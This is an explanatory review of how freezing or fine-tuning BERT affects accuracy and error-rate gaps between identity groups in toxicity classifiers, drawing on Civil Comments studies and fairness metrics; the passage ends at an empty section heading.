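# Frozen and fine-tuned BERT in toxicity classification: what happens to accuracy gaps between identity groups

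## Toxicity classifiers, the two ways to use BERT, and how group gaps are measured

A toxicity classifier scores a text, usually an online comment, by how likely readers are to find it toxic. Website operators use the scores to delete comments, send them to a moderator, or decide the order they appear in. What counts as toxic is partly subjective, but much of the research follows Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, in calling a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make people leave the discussion.

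Many of these classifiers use BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018 and that turns a text into a list of numbers. Developers can leave BERT as Google trained it and fit a small classifier to the numbers, or they can continue training all of BERT on comments that people have marked as toxic or non-toxic. Continued training, or fine-tuning, usually makes the classifier more accurate overall. It is much less clear whether fine-tuning makes accuracy more even between comments that mention different groups, such as Muslims, women or gay people, or just shifts the errors from some groups to others. No published study seems to train both versions on the same toxicity data and report accuracy group by group. The evidence consists of partial comparisons, and interpreting them requires understanding what BERT does and what each fairness measure counts.

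### How identity words came to raise toxicity scores

Concern about how toxicity classifiers treat identity groups predates BERT. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia Talk pages, where editors argue about articles. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training data caused this, because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 0.58). On such data, a model that treats the word itself as evidence of toxicity is right more often than not, so training to minimise error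 pushes the model towards that rule.

Slides from a Jigsaw talk at the Data Council conference list more cases. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82 out of 1, and a one-line definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

To test their diagnosis, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, that contained the identity terms most skewed towards toxic comments. They retrained the classifier and ran it on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting some fifty identity terms into the same templates. For each term they computed how often the classifier flagged a harmless sentence, then summed the deviations from the overall rate. The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 random passages instead left it at 77.72, so the improvement did not come from the extra volume of text. Skewed data therefore explained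 a good part of the problem, but far from all of it. The totals are too large for fifty-odd terms in a single model, so they presumably pool the ten training runs of each version.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, describe this as selection bias, meaning that the training comments are a skewed sample from an imagined population in which mentioning a group carries no information about toxicity. Part of the skew comes from how people collect the comments. Harmful posts make up at most 3% of tweets, as Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, so people who build datasets often search for them using lists of hateful words and heated topics. That ties some words to the toxic label before raters read any comments, and the raters then add errors of their own.

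These results came from a convolutional network, an older kind of model. BERT adds another possible source of bias, because it has already learned associations from its pre-training text. Researchers use "upstream bias" for group associations measurable in the pre-trained model before any task training, and "downstream bias" for differences between groups in the finished classifier's behaviour. How much downstream bias comes from upstream bias is one of the main disputes.

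### BERT as an encoder with a head

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker token in front. The base version, the usual choice in toxicity research, then passes the tokens through 12 layers. Each layer recalculates a vector of 768 numbers for every token, using the vectors of all the other tokens in the text. This stack of layers is called the encoder and has about 110 million adjustable weights. The marker's vector after the last layer serves as the embedding of the whole text.

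The weights come from pre-training. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the selected tokens from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text. This stage used no toxicity labels, but the model had to predict which words tend to occur near "Muslim" or "woman", which is how social associations can get into the encoder.

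Devlin and colleagues turn the encoder into a classifier by adding a single layer, called the classification head, and converting its output into probabilities. The head has one row of 768 weights per class, so a classifier with two classes, toxic and non-toxic, needs 1,536 weights. Some developers use a slightly larger head with two or three layers.

Write f for the encoder, as Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, do, and g for the head. Let x₁ to xₙ be the training comments, y₁ to yₙ their labels, and L the loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. With frozen embeddings the encoder f₀ is a fixed function of the text, and training chooses only the head's weights w:

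minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ L( g(f₀(xᵢ); w), yᵢ )

Full fine-tuning chooses the encoder's weights θ as well, starting from their pre-trained values:

minimise over w and θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L( g(f(xᵢ; θ); w), yᵢ )

Both formulas minimise average error and contain no term for fairness. The literature calls this ordinary training empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Some methods fall between freezing BERT and fine-tuning all of it, such as adapters, which are small trainable modules inside an otherwise fixed encoder.

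A frozen classifier can use only the distinctions f₀ already makes. If two comments have almost the same embedding, a simple head will give them almost the same score, whatever their labels. Skewed labels can still affect the head. If the 768 numbers encode whether a comment mentions gay people, as they very likely do, the head can put weight on that and reproduce the error that Dixon and colleagues found. Fine-tuning lets the labels change every weight, so the classifier can learn to tell a slur from a self-description, but it can also learn to associate a group more strongly with toxicity.

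A frozen classifier's performance depends a lot on which vectors go into the head. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the vector for the [CLS] marker is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, so many developers average the vectors of all the tokens instead. On finding names of people and places in news text, full fine-tuning of BERT-base reached an F1 score of 96.4, compared with 94.9 for frozen vectors from the last layer and 96.1 for frozen vectors from the last four layers combined. The frozen scores are close to the fine-tuned one, but the frozen versions had an additional two-layer network on top, which is far larger than a small head. A large deficit for frozen embeddings in a toxicity paper may therefore result more from a poor choice of vector than from freezing itself.

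A cleaner comparison holds the head constant and changes only the encoder. Kramp, Cassani and Emmery (2023) did this in *Native Language Identification with Big Bird Embeddings*, where the task was to identify which of 23 native languages the writer of an English text speaks. They used Big Bird, a relative of BERT for longer texts. The same logistic regression reached 49.3% accuracy on pre-trained embeddings and 65.4% on fine-tuned ones. On texts about topics absent from the fine-tuning data, the figures were 77.4% and 85.5%. These differences in accuracy reflect the quality of the embeddings, since the head was the same. Applying this design to toxicity data and reporting results by group would answer most of the question about BERT directly.

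### How fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes on five language tasks. They sorted the embeddings from before and after fine-tuning into non-overlapping clusters, each containing a single label. A label needs many clusters when its texts are scattered among those of other labels. On a task with 50 types of question, BERT-base needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, close to the minimum of 50, while accuracy rose from 85.24% to 90.36%. Where the labels already occupied separate regions, fine-tuning pushed the regions further apart, even though a classification head could have separated them without this.

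So fine-tuning pulls texts of the same class together. For group gaps, the more interesting question is how it affects distinctions that the labels leave out. Zhou and Srikumar tested this in an experiment on grammar. They measured how well a classifier could tell apart 40 functions of prepositions from BERT-base embeddings. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 87.75%. They then fine-tuned the encoder to recognise parts of speech, a task in which every preposition gets the same label. All 40 categories moved closer to their neighbours, and accuracy fell to 83.24%. Fine-tuning on a related preposition task instead raised accuracy slightly, to 88.53%.

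Toxicity labels also don't record which group a comment mentions. If group mentions were unrelated to toxicity in the training data, fine-tuning would probably blur the differences between them, as it blurred the differences between prepositions. In real datasets, group mentions and toxicity are correlated, so information about the group helps predict the label, and fine-tuning may keep that information or even sharpen it. This reasoning extrapolates from grammar to toxicity and could be wrong, but it explains why nobody can predict the effect of fine-tuning on group gaps from first principles.

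Fine-tuning also rearranges the embeddings less than one might infer from the cluster counts. Even in the upper layers, which change most, the distances between label clusters after fine-tuning correlated above 0.5 with the original distances. The new arrangement also holds less well for unseen texts. In a smaller BERT, fine-tuning made the layouts of the training and test embeddings less similar on all four tasks where Zhou and Srikumar could measure it. For parts of speech, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.72.

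At the far end of this process lies what theorists call neural collapse. As *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, defines it, every training text's embedding converges on the average embedding of its class, so that the scatter within classes vanishes:

(1/Kn) Σₖ Σᵢ (fₖᵢ − μₖ)(fₖᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ → 0

Here K is the number of classes, n the number of texts in each, fₖᵢ the embedding of text i in class k, and μₖ the class average. Under complete collapse, a toxic comment about Muslims and a toxic comment about Christians would have the same embedding, so no head could treat them differently. More generally, Chi and colleagues point out that if the embedding carries no information about the group once the true label is fixed, the classifier's error rates are the same for every group. BERT does not seem to collapse completely in practice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025)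 tracked a measure of collapse while BERT-base trained on Civil Comments, a large toxicity dataset, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. Embeddings within a class still differ, and some of that difference can reflect which groups the texts mention.

### The Wikipedia and Civil Comments data

Most of the experiments use two collections of comments, both from Jigsaw. One is the Wikipedia Talk data, which Dixon and colleagues used. A later version has six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Detoxify, a popular free software library, includes a BERT-base model that its developers fully fine-tuned on these six labels. *NLPGuard* (2024), which studies how far such models rely on words about protected groups, ran this model on 153,164 test comments, and the model flagged 36,148 (23.6%) as toxic. The Wikipedia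 comments have no identity annotations, so researchers who want results by group have to search for identity words or write artificial sentences.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released the Civil Comments dataset with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. It contains about 1.8 million comments from online forums, labeled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, paid raters also recorded which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races or ethnicities, and disabilities the text refers to. Raters can catch a reference such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity words would miss. The data was also used in a public competition, and papers call it Civil Comments, Jigsaw or Jigsaw unintended bias more or less interchangeably.

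The toxicity label is the share of raters who voted a comment toxic. Most comments had four or six raters (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021, *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*). Researchers usually count a comment as toxic if at least half its raters voted that way, so a comment that splits its raters evenly gets the same binary label as one that every rater voted toxic.

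Toxic comments make up 8% of the dataset, so a classifier that never flags anything is 92% accurate. The share is higher among comments that mention an identity group, and it varies by group: 13.7% for women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay people. Part of the variation may come from how the identity sample was selected, since Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of the comments so that raters would see identity references often.

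In this literature, a subgroup is the set of comments that mention an identity. A man's insult aimed at women belongs to the female subgroup, and a Muslim's comment about football belongs to no religious subgroup. Neither dataset records who wrote each comment, so results by subgroup can show that a classifier makes it harder to talk about Islam on a website, but not that it treats Muslim writers worse, even if that seems plausible.

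### Accuracy gaps and other measures

Take the test comments that mention group g and count four outcomes. True positives (TP) are toxic comments that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are toxic comments that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless comments that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless comments that it passes. The common measures follow from these counts:

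- Accuracy: Acc(g) = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). The accuracy gap between groups A and B is Acc(A) − Acc(B). Over the whole test set this is the global gap; it is also possible to compute it inside a cluster of similar comments.
- False positive rate: FPR(g) = FP / (FP + TN).
- False negative rate: FNR(g) = FN / (FN + TP). The true positive rate, TPR, is 1 − FNR.
- Equalized-odds gap: |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| + |FPR(A) − FPR(B)|.
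- Balanced accuracy: (TPR + TNR) / 2, where TNR, the accuracy on harmless comments, is 1 − FPR.
- Worst-group accuracy: the lowest accuracy on any combination of identity and label. With two groups it is the smallest of TPR(A), TNR(A), TPR(B) and TNR(B).
- Subgroup AUC: the probability that a random toxic comment about g gets a higher score than a random harmless comment about g.

A false positive suppresses a harmless comment, and a false negative leaves an abusive one up. Accuracy combines both errors, weighted by the share of comments about a group that are toxic. If π is that share, then Acc = 1 − π × FNR − (1 − π) × FPR, so two groups with identical error rates can have different accuracies. Suppose a classifier misses half of all toxic comments and flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever group they mention. With the toxic shares in Civil Comments, its accuracy would be 6.6 percentage points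 higher on comments about women than on comments about gay people.

Equalized odds avoids that because it requires equal true and false positive rates and does not depend on the mix of labels. But papers combine the two differences in several ways. Some take the sum, as above, while others take the larger of the two or the average. Chi and colleagues sum each group's distance from the overall rate. For two groups that together make up the test set, this equals the formula in the list, but with more groups, such as fifty identity terms, the sum grows. Gaps from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper defines them.

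AUC is useful because it needs no threshold between toxic and non-toxic. But subgroup AUC compares comments about a group only with each other, so it can't detect when a classifier scores all of them too high, as long as their order stays the same. Borkan and colleagues found this problem in an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity service. On artificial sentences containing the word "homosexual", Perspective's subgroup AUC was 0.98. Its background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC, which compares harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences about other groups, was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

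Subgroup AUC also tends to rise when the classifier improves overall. Nanda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT classifiers with several strategies for using unreliable labels, and the classifiers ranked the same by subgroup AUC as by overall AUC. Yet in every version, a harmless comment about an identity group received a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment about something else 67.7% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for an even-handed model. Since fine-tuning normally improves overall performance, a higher subgroup AUC after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the classifier has become fairer.

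### An invented example

Suppose 10% of the comments about group A and 30% of the comments about group B are toxic. The error rates below are made up.

| | Frozen, A | Frozen, B | Fine-tuned, A | Fine-tuned, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| False negative rate | 60% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 75% | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

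Fine-tuning shrinks the accuracy gap from 10 points to 7, but it widens the false positive gap from 0 to 10 points and the equalized-odds gap from 0 to 20. The original accuracy gap came entirely from the groups' different shares of toxic comments. Balanced accuracy is equal for the two groups both before and after fine-tuning, and worst-group accuracy doubles from 40% to 80%, so a report that gave only the accuracy measures would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning helped everybody. Out of 1,000 comments about each group, the frozen model wrongly flags 90 harmless ones about A and 70 about B, while the fine-tuned model wrongly flags 45 and 105. On a site that deletes flagged comments automatically, fine-tuning leaves people who write harmless comments about group B worse off, although they also see far less abuse.

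### How large a gap has to be before it means anything

Subgroups are often small, and some gaps are just luck in which comments ended up in the test set. For accuracies p(A) and p(B), measured on n(A) and n(B) separate comments, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p(A)(1 − p(A)) / n(A) + p(B)(1 − p(B)) / n(B) ]

and a 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors to either side. In the example, with 1,000 comments per group, the frozen model's 10-point gap has a standard error of 1.8 points and is clearly real. With 100 comments per group the standard error is 5.6 points, and the same gap could well be chance.

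The formula also works for error rates, but n is then only the number of harmless comments or the number of toxic ones, and the toxic ones are often few. Civil Comments contains 1,291 comments that mention heterosexual people, of which roughly 294 are toxic. A test set with a tenth of the data would have about 29 toxic comments. If a classifier missed 30% of them, that rate would have a standard error of 8.5 points, and comparing it with another group's rate would add more uncertainty.

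A change in a gap is even harder to establish. If the two models in the example had separate test sets of 1,000 comments per group, the fall from 10 points to 7 would have a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same comments usually gives a smaller standard error, but calculating it requires the predictions for each comment, which a published table of accuracies does not contain. The formula also leaves out variation from training. The same model makes somewhat different mistakes when trained again from another random starting point, which is why Dixon and colleagues trained each version ten times and Nanda and colleagues five.

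## Classifiers trained on frozen BERT embeddings

In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) froze BERT-base, trained several small add-ons on Civil Comments, and measured the gap between comments that mention Muslims and all other comments. The comparison group therefore includes comments about Christians, comments about women, and comments that mention no identity group. The training set had 269,038 comments and the test set had 133,782.

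The simplest addition to BERT was a linear head with about 1,500 weights. A non-linear head, with hidden layers of 768 and 128 units, had roughly 690,000. The other versions kept the linear head and added 4, 8 or 10 "trigger tokens" to every comment. These are artificial tokens, and training adjusts their input vectors, so ten of them add 7,680 trainable numbers. BERT's own weights stay fixed, but the trigger tokens still change the comment's embedding because each layer computes a token's vector using all the other tokens.

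With ordinary training, balanced accuracy was 57.3% for the linear head, 59.3% for the non-linear head and 58.3% with ten trigger tokens. The equalized-odds gaps were 0.314, 0.326 and 0.348, respectively. The table gives averages over five training runs, taken from the paper's appendix, with standard deviations for the gaps. The linear head's balanced accuracy is 58.4% in the appendix but 57.3% in the main text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

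| Trained on top of frozen BERT | Balanced accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic-parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 58.4% | 0.314 ± 0.026 | 0.246 ± 0.011 |
| Non-linear head | 59.3% | 0.326 ± 0.006 | 0.261 ± 0.003 |
| 4 trigger tokens | 57.5% | 0.360 ± 0.090 | 0.268 ± 0.037 |
| 8 trigger tokens | 58.2% | 0.317 ± 0.060 | 0.254 ± 0.032 |
| 10 trigger tokens | 58.3% | 0.348 ± 0.070 | 0.234 ± 0.043 |

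So a head with about 450 times as many weights did not shrink the gap. It didn't clearly widen it either, because the differences between versions are small next to the variation between runs. (Fine-tuned models have the same problem: Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, found that fairness can vary even more than accuracy with the random starting point.)

The equalized-odds gap here is the sum of the differences for both labels, so a paper that averaged them would report 0.157 for the same linear head. The sum doesn't separate the two kinds of error, but the demographic-parity gap in the last column helps to do so. It is the difference between the groups in the share of comments that the classifier flags, whatever their true labels. If a quarter of the comments about Muslims are toxic, a 31-point difference in true positive rates would change the share flagged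 by about 8 points. A higher share of toxic comments would add only a few more, because the classifier separates the labels so weakly. The actual difference in the share flagged is 24.6 points, so most of the equalized-odds gap probably comes from false positives, presumably on harmless comments about Muslims, although the paper reports only absolute differences and not their direction.

### Correcting the head without touching the encoder

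Sattigeri and colleagues built these classifiers to test a correction they call Fair-IJ. It estimates which training comments widen the gap, then adjusts the trained weights roughly as if those comments had never been in the data. For a linear head it works like this:

1. Train the head in the ordinary way, which gives weights ŵ.
2. Measure the gap M on 45,180 validation comments, using average scores instead of yes-or-no decisions so that M has a gradient ∇M with respect to the weights.
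3. For each training comment n, compute the gradient gₙ of its loss and then its influence on the gap, Iₙ = −∇M(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ gₙ. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive Iₙ means that giving the comment more weight in training would widen the gap.
4. Take the k comments with the largest positive influence and shift the weights to w_fair = ŵ + Σ H⁻¹ gₘ, where the sum runs over those k comments.
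5. Try values of k up to 2,000 and keep the one with the smallest gap on the validation comments.

The maximum of 2,000 comments is less than 1% of the training set, and the head is never retrained. Calculating H⁻¹ takes the most computation, so Sattigeri and colleagues approximate it. They compute the product H⁻¹∇M once, and then each comment's influence takes a single dot product.

For the linear head, the demographic-parity gap fell from 0.246 to 0.011, and balanced accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. Correcting for equalized odds instead reduced that gap from 0.314 to 0.125 and left balanced accuracy about the same, at 58.6%. Results for the non-linear head were almost identical. With ten trigger tokens, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.348 to 0.110, and balanced accuracy fell by about one point.

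The demographic-parity result looks more impressive but is harder to interpret. If comments about Muslims are toxic more often, as the Civil Comments figures for other identity groups suggest, a classifier can flag comments about both groups equally often only if its error rates differ between them, for instance because it misses more of the abuse aimed at Muslims. Equalized odds doesn't have this problem, and about 40% of the original gap on that measure remained.

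Gap regularisation, which adds the gap itself to the training loss as a penalty, also reduced the linear head's equalized-odds gap, to 0.144 according to the appendix and 0.133 according to the main text. Penalising statistical dependence between predictions and group helped when the penalty was weak, but at full strength it widened the gap to 0.372 and left balanced accuracy at only 53.0%.

### What the correction reveals about the origin of the gap

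The correction left BERT's weights unchanged, so the frozen embeddings already contained enough information for a classification head with about the same balanced accuracy and a 60% smaller equalized-odds gap. Much of the original gap arose when ordinary training fitted a head to the Civil Comments labels, and pre-training did not make the gap unavoidable.

These results don't show that a few hundred bad comments caused the gap. Sattigeri and colleagues didn't retrain the head without those comments. They estimated how removing them would shift the weights, multiplied that estimate by factors from 0.01 to 10, and kept the factor that gave the smallest validation gap. Fair-IJ may therefore succeed partly because it is a good way to search for fairer weights, whatever the removed comments contain.

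The result also doesn't rule out pre-training as a cause of the gaps. Sattigeri and colleagues repeated the trigger-token experiment with T5, a larger language model from Google. Ordinary training gave equalized-odds gaps of 0.141 to 0.150, less than half of BERT's, at a slightly higher balanced accuracy of 59% to 60%. The comments and labels were the same, so something about the pre-trained model matters a lot. It could be the pre-training text, the size or the architecture, but we can't tell which by comparing only two models. Sattigeri and colleagues also report no standard deviations for the T5 results.

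The bigger problem is that all of these classifiers are poor. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. A classifier at 58.4% that flags 5% of harmless comments catches only 22% of the toxic ones. Closing a gap is easy when accuracy is already this low, because a classifier that flags comments at random has no gap. The corrected T5 models come close to random flagging. With four trigger tokens, the equalized-odds gap was 0.019, but balanced accuracy had dropped to 52.8%.

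Freezing is probably not the main reason for the low accuracy. Both heads used BERT's pooled vector, which standard BERT software derives from the marker at the start of the text. Devlin and colleagues had warned that this marker's vector is a bad summary before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-tuning a Classifier Help in Low-budget Scenarios?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2024) instead averaged the token vectors from BERT's second-to-last layer. A linear classifier trained on these averages reached an F1 score of 0.57 on Civil Comments, where F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic comments caught. With 8% of comments toxic, that score implies a balanced accuracy of at least about 70%.

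That is still well below the 0.70 of their fully fine-tuned BERT, and slightly below the 0.60 of a linear classifier that used counts of words and short phrases without BERT. Frozen embeddings seem to lose some of the wording that marks a comment as toxic. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues report no results by subgroup, so we can't check whether the Muslim gap would be smaller or larger in their better frozen classifier.

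Sattigeri and colleagues also don't compare their results with a fully fine-tuned BERT. That model's gap under ordinary training could be well below 0.314 if fine-tuning helps the encoder distinguish abuse of a group from mere mention of it. The gap could also be larger, because a classifier that catches most toxic comments has more room for its true positive rates to differ. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes a similar comparison on photographs in which a bird's background usually matches its type. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% for a retrained last layer on an encoder not trained on the task, and 92.9% after fine-tuning.

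### Fair Mixup and comments about Black and Asian people

In *Fair Mixup*, Chuang and Mroueh (2021) studied the 22,835 Civil Comments that mention Black or Asian people. They chose these groups because their toxicity rates differ the most: 18.8% of the comments mentioning Black people are toxic, compared with 6.4% of those mentioning Asian people. They trained a three-layer network on frozen 768-dimensional BERT embeddings of the comments. Because of the difference in toxicity rates, even a perfect classifier would have a demographic-parity gap of 12.4 points, so they also measured equalized odds.

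Their analysis of a simpler case, a linear head v with a simplified loss, helps to explain where a gap on frozen embeddings comes from. Let δ_tox be the average embedding of toxic comments minus the average embedding of harmless ones, and δ_grp the average for one group minus the average for the other. Ordinary training makes v proportional to δ_tox. The difference between the groups' average scores is then proportional to the dot product δ_tox · δ_grp, which means that the head produces a gap to the extent that the direction from harmless to toxic overlaps with the direction from one group to the other. Adding a penalty on the squared gap changes the solution to

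v = (1/λ₂) [ δ_tox − (δ_grp · δ_tox) / (‖δ_grp‖² + λ₂/λ₁) × δ_grp ]

where λ₁ is the strength of the fairness penalty and λ₂ that of a standard penalty on large weights. As λ₁ grows, the second term removes everything in δ_tox that points along δ_grp, and the gap in average scores goes to zero. Any real evidence of toxicity in that direction goes too.

The two directions can overlap because pre-training placed words for a group close to insults, or because comments about that group are more often toxic in the training set, which pulls the average toxic embedding towards the group. When 18.8% of comments about Black people and 6.4% of comments about Asian people are toxic, the second effect would occur even if the encoder had learned no stereotypes, as long as it could distinguish the two sets of comments. Both causes affect the same dot product, so results from one frozen encoder and one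 dataset can't separate them.

A penalty on the gap has a practical weakness, which is that it can work on the training data and fail on new comments. Chuang and Mroueh saw this on census data, where gap regularisation beat their method in training but lost to it in testing. Fair mixup tries to avoid the problem by also controlling what happens between the groups. It takes an embedding z₀ from one group and z₁ from the other, and blends them into t·z₀ + (1 − t)·z₁. Averaging the classifier's score over many such pairs gives a curve μ(t) that runs from one group's average score to the other's. The ordinary gap is |μ(0) − μ(1)|, the difference between the ends. Fair mixup penalises the total movement along the way:

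∫₀¹ |dμ/dt| dt

This is never smaller than the gap, and it is much larger when the curve rises and falls in between. For equalized odds, the method only blends comments that have the same label, toxic or harmless.

On the toxicity data, the competing methods all produced curves shaped like an upside-down U, with blends scoring higher than either group. Fair mixup produced an almost straight line with a small slope. Chuang and Mroueh then varied the strength of the penalty and plotted each gap against average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. Averaged over ten retrainings, fair mixup gave a better trade-off than gap regularisation or adversarial training, for both demographic parity and equalized odds. This is a second case in which changing only the head reduced the gap considerably, with different groups and a more flexible head than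 in the first.

Chuang and Mroueh report their toxicity results only as curves, which makes them hard to compare with the numbers from Sattigeri and colleagues. The results also compare average scores rather than decisions, and Chuang and Mroueh show how this can mislead. Suppose a classifier gives 60% of one group a score of 1 and the rest 0, and gives everyone in the other group 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, so the measured gap is zero, but a threshold of 0.5 flags 60% of the first group and all of the second. To address this, they repeated their census experiment with nine thresholds, but they show no such check for toxicity.

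### Frozen sentence encoders in current hate speech research

Frozen encoders are still useful when labels are scarce. With 100 to 1,000 training comments from Civil Comments, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues got an average F1 of 0.32 from the linear classifier on frozen BERT and 0.26 from full fine-tuning. By 2025 and 2026, researchers using frozen embeddings had largely moved from BERT to sentence encoders, models trained to summarise a whole text in one vector.

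Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, tested six of these encoders without fine-tuning and trained a classifier made of decision trees on each one's vectors. The best overall accuracies were 81.0% for Lithuanian, 92.2% for Russian and 77.2% for English. The Lithuanian comments came with subject categories, but the researchers merged the categories into hateful and neutral for the experiment and left assessment of bias to future work.

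Keeping the categories would have been useful because the share of hateful comments differs between them. In the Lithuanian data, 83% of the comments on gender and sexual orientation are hateful, compared with 46% of those on religion. A classifier could flag every comment on gender and sexual orientation and be right about five in six of them. Dixon and colleagues found the same kind of skew behind the high scores for the word "gay", and a better encoder does not remove that skew.

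In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) come closer to the comparison that toxicity research lacks by running four modern encoders both frozen and fine-tuned. On tweets from US extremist groups, fine-tuning raised macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, from 72.8 to 79.6 for the smallest encoder, E5, and from 79.8 to 81.2 for the largest, NV-Embed. A large frozen encoder can thus match a small fine-tuned one and has less to gain from fine-tuning.

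They don't break these scores down by target group, although three of their four datasets contain information on which groups the texts target. They do briefly check an NV-Embed classifier on a few template sentences. A sentence calling a group stupid got a hate score of 0.69 for Jews, 0.65 for Black people and 0.53 for white people. Because these sentences are all insults, they can't show whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless mentions of a group, and there are too few of them to estimate a gap.

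Recent studies of fairness between groups mostly use fine-tuned models. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) measures the group fairness of fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models on Civil Comments, and *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also fine-tunes the models it evaluates.

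## Fully fine-tuned encoders and the missing direct comparison

Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained three kinds of classifier on 1.6 million comments from Civil Comments and tested them on 300,000 others. The simplest was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give rare words more weight. The second was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes words in order, and the third was a fully fine-tuned BERT-base. They didn't include a frozen BERT, but all three classifiers had the same training comments and labels, so the comparison shows which groups benefit when only the model improves.

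| Subgroup AUC for comments about | TF-IDF | LSTM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.674 | 0.787 | 0.842 |
| Gay people | 0.669 | 0.783 | 0.848 |
| White people | 0.693 | 0.800 | 0.855 |
| Muslims | 0.670 | 0.826 | 0.873 |
| Jews | 0.657 | 0.845 | 0.894 |
| Mental illness | 0.734 | 0.869 | 0.926 |
| Men | 0.730 | 0.870 | 0.926 |
| Christians | 0.707 | 0.888 | 0.929 |
| Women | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.957 |
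| *All test comments (overall AUC)* | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.930 |
| *Highest subgroup minus lowest* | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.115 |

BERT has the highest AUC for every group, but the order of the groups barely changes between models. Comments about Black, gay, white, Muslim and Jewish people have the five lowest AUCs under all three models. From the LSTM to BERT, AUC rose by an average of 0.054 for these five groups and 0.061 for the other four, so the groups remained about as far apart as before.

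Error rates for different identity groups are further apart in relative terms with BERT than with the LSTM. Given a random toxic comment and a random harmless one, both about women, BERT rates the harmless one as more toxic 4.3% of the time. For comments about Black people, it does so 15.8% of the time, nearly four times as often. With the LSTM, the worst and best groups differ by a factor of two.

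I don't read much into the wider spread of AUCs under BERT, because Bikkanur and Zorian report only one result per model and no error bars.

They also fine-tuned a second BERT on 360,975 comments. Its overall AUC was 0.970. Its subgroup AUCs had a spread of 0.077, and the same five groups scored lowest. The paper doesn't explain why less than a quarter of the data produced a better classifier. The order of the groups is the reliable part of these results.

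Bikkanur and Zorian suggest that comments about women, men and Christians do best because the training data contains more of them. That can't be the whole explanation, since comments about mental illness are the rarest in their test set (978, compared with 2,959 about Black people) and still rank near the top.

They also fine-tuned a counterpart to the second BERT on the same number of comments, hardly any of which mentioned an identity. For comments about gay people, leaving out nearly all the identity comments raised the BPSN AUC from 0.87 to 0.944, so harmless comments about gay people were less likely to outscore toxic comments about other things. BNSP AUC, which compares toxic comments about the group with harmless comments about other things, fell from 0.973 to 0.927. Subgroup AUC also fell, from 0.861 to 0.817. Both models started from the same pre-trained encoder, so the difference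 came from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the identity comments made BERT better at recognising abuse of gay people, but it also raised the scores of harmless comments that mention them.

Khan (2023), *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization*, compares fine-tuned BERT with logistic regression on TF-IDF features, and the groups do rank differently under the two models. Comments about gay people had the second-highest subgroup AUC under logistic regression and the lowest under BERT. But the logistic regression had an overall AUC of 0.56, close to guessing, so its ranking of the groups is unreliable.

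### Fourteen fine-tuned models and eleven random seeds

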